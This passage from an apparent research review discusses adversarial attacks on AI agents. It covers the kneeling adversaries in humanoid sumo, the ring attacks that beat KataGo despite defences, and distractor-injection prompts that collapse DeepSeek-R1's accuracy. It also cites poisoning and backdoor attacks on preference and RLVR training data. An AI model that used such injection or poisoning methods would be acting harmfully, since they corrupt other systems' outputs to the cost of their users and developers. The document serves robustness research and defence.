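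The attack's success varied between victims and between games. In humanoid sumo, where falling over loses the game, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims trained in the same way. The attack was also much weaker in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the adversary controls only 15 of the numbers the victim observes there, compared with 24 in humanoid sumo.

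Training the runner against its adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but a new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversary won by lying down where the runner would trip over it, so the defence may have removed some of the runner's confusion and left a more ordinary weakness.

### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

These humanoids weren't especially skilled, so better training might have removed their weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, capture groups by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board.

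KataGo learned by playing against itself. One part of its neural network suggests moves, and another estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo uses both to search possible continuations, and more search generally makes it stronger.

Wang and colleagues trained adversaries against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversaries could run KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to its weights. The first adversary got KataGo to pass while it was behind under the rules it had trained on, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a written rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

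A second adversary exploited a much more serious weakness by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo far stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions. Training this adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

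The adversary lost to human amateurs, so it had not become a great Go player. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in which an opponent was building a ring. This almost completely stopped the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games.

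Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested later versions of this defence and two alternatives. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers trained a new Go program with a different type of neural network, called a vision transformer. New ring attacks worked on all of them:

| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Positions examined per move by the victim |
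|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 4,096 |
| Practice positions, May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the table doesn't rank the defences. The nine rounds did make attacks harder. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's compute, won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move but only 4% when it examined 4,096.

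Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that didn't use rings. It led the December 2023 version to give away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevented that version from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

### Why didn't an exact reward help?

The result of a Go game is an exact reward, but a program learns only from the games it plays. If a certain position appears in one practice game in a million and the program always loses from it, learning to handle the position would raise its average win rate by at most one in a million. Training therefore gives little reward for fixing the weakness, even though an adversary that can produce the position every time wins every game.

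Self-play may make such gaps more likely, because the opponent has the same skills and habits as the program. Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely cause of the ring weakness. The weakness appears in several Go programs, including their vision transformer, so the usual type of neural network can't be the only cause. But they didn't test the self-play explanation by training a program against more varied opponents, and they acknowledge that the problem could come from deep learning more generally.

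Narrow coverage also can't fully explain why the defences failed. The defended programs had practised on many ring positions, but they had learned to answer particular attacks without learning the general idea, and they still lost to variations that people find no harder to handle.

KataGo is trained on an exact reward but relies on a learned estimate of its chance of winning, which can be as wrong as the critic's estimates were in CoinRun. In games it lost to the ring attack, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. A learned reward would add another source of error, but an exact reward doesn't prevent errors in this estimate.

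### Irrelevant text and reasoning models

Language models trained with RLVR can fail when a prompt contains text that has nothing to do with the question. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added three kinds of distracting text to 11 sets of tasks: random documents, unrelated chat histories, and misleading passages written to resemble the question. These are average scores:

| Model | No added text | Random document | Unrelated chat | Misleading passage |
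|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The drop in the last row is so large partly because Lee and colleagues average the scores using the harmonic mean, which gives very low scores a large influence. The smallest model scored only 0.8 on one set of tasks with misleading passages. With an ordinary average, its score falls from 48.5 to 26.8, which is still a large drop, but 45% instead of 81%.

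Nobody searched for the most damaging random documents and chats, so those results measure distribution shift more than resistance to attack. They also can't show which kind of reward caused the weakness, because the models differ in many other ways and DeepSeek-R1 was trained on both kinds.

In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on prompts with distracting text, using either a reward for the right answer alone or one that also rewarded the model for identifying the helpful information. With misleading passages, the average score rose from 24.6 before training to 31.5 with the first reward and 33.4 with the second. With random documents, it rose from 35.7 to 38.1 and 44.7, respectively. (The paper prints 55.5 for the last figure, but its scores on the individual tasks average 44.7.) Rewarding part of the reasoning as well as the answer raised scores further, but it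 changed what the reward measured, so the experiment doesn't compare a learned reward with a specified one.

In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked models by inserting an unrelated task, such as a mathematics problem, into the prompt with an instruction to work on it. On a set of general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 89.2% to below 1%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 99.0% to between 84.9% and 89.9%, depending on the inserted task. Simple commands without a task lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy as much, so its main weakness was probably a tendency to follow inserted instructions.

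This study also includes a fairly close comparison between a version of OLMo 2 7B trained on preference pairs and the same model after additional RLVR. Zhang and colleagues write that RLVR made the model more accurate without distractors but less robust to them. Their table shows the opposite on both points. With an arithmetic distractor, for example, the table gives 9.66% on general-knowledge questions for the model with RLVR and 0.68% for the one without. Swapping the column labels would make the table agree with the text, so the labels may be wrong.

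Even with the labels settled, the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of the reward source. Both models were trained on preferences, and one then received more training of a different kind. A fair test would need a third model whose extra training also used preferences.

Training on examples of the attack helped much more than these differences suggest. Qwen3-8B answered about 4% of general-knowledge questions correctly under attack. Training it to imitate good responses to attacked prompts raised this to 55.8%, while training it only on preferences between good and bad responses left it at 4.9%. Zhang and colleagues used more examples for imitation than for preferences, so the gap can't be attributed to the method alone. They also didn't search for new attacks on the improved models, and new attacks are what defeated the Go defences.

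### An experiment that would isolate the reward

The game with the runner and the blocker would be a good place to compare reward sources, because a program can tell exactly whether the runner crosses the line. Researchers could train three groups of runners that differ only in their reward:

| Group | Reward during training |
|---|---|
| True reward | 1 for crossing the line, 0 otherwise |
| Learned reward | A preference model fitted to comparisons based on the true reward |
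| Flawed specified reward | Forward speed, whether or not the runner crosses the line |

The training data would have to be protected, since attackers can poison both preference data (*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) and RLVR data (*Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers would then freeze every runner and train a new adversary against each one. Reusing one adversary would be unfair because it would have learned only one runner's weaknesses. Each adversary would get the same number of training steps and the same access to its runner, and would earn a reward whenever the runner failed to cross the line. If adversaries instead tried to lower each runner's own training reward, the three groups would face different attacks.

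The final win rate alone might not show how hard the attack was. Tseng and colleagues also measure robustness by the compute needed to train a successful adversary, so the researchers could record how long each adversary must train before it wins half its games. A separate test could alter the runner's observations, with the same limit on the size of the changes and the same number of attempts for every group.

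The comparison also needs to account for how well the runners perform without an attack. Suppose runners trained on the true reward finish 80% of races normally and 30% under attack, while those trained on the learned reward finish 60% and 30%. The attack lowers the first group's rate by 50 points and the second's by only 30, even though both groups finish equally often under attack. Comparing runners that perform equally well against normal opponents would avoid this problem. Each group would also need many runners, because the results varied so much between sumo wrestlers trained the same way.

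The experiment could also test the coverage explanation. Half of each group would train against old versions of one opponent, and the other half against a varied set that included adversaries. If narrow coverage is the main problem, varied opponents should help all three groups more than changing the reward does.

A similar test for language models could use mathematics problems. One model would get its training rewards from an exact answer checker, another from a learned judge, and a third from a checker with a known loophole. An attacker would get the same number of attempts on each model to find distracting text that makes it answer wrongly, and the exact checker would score the answers.
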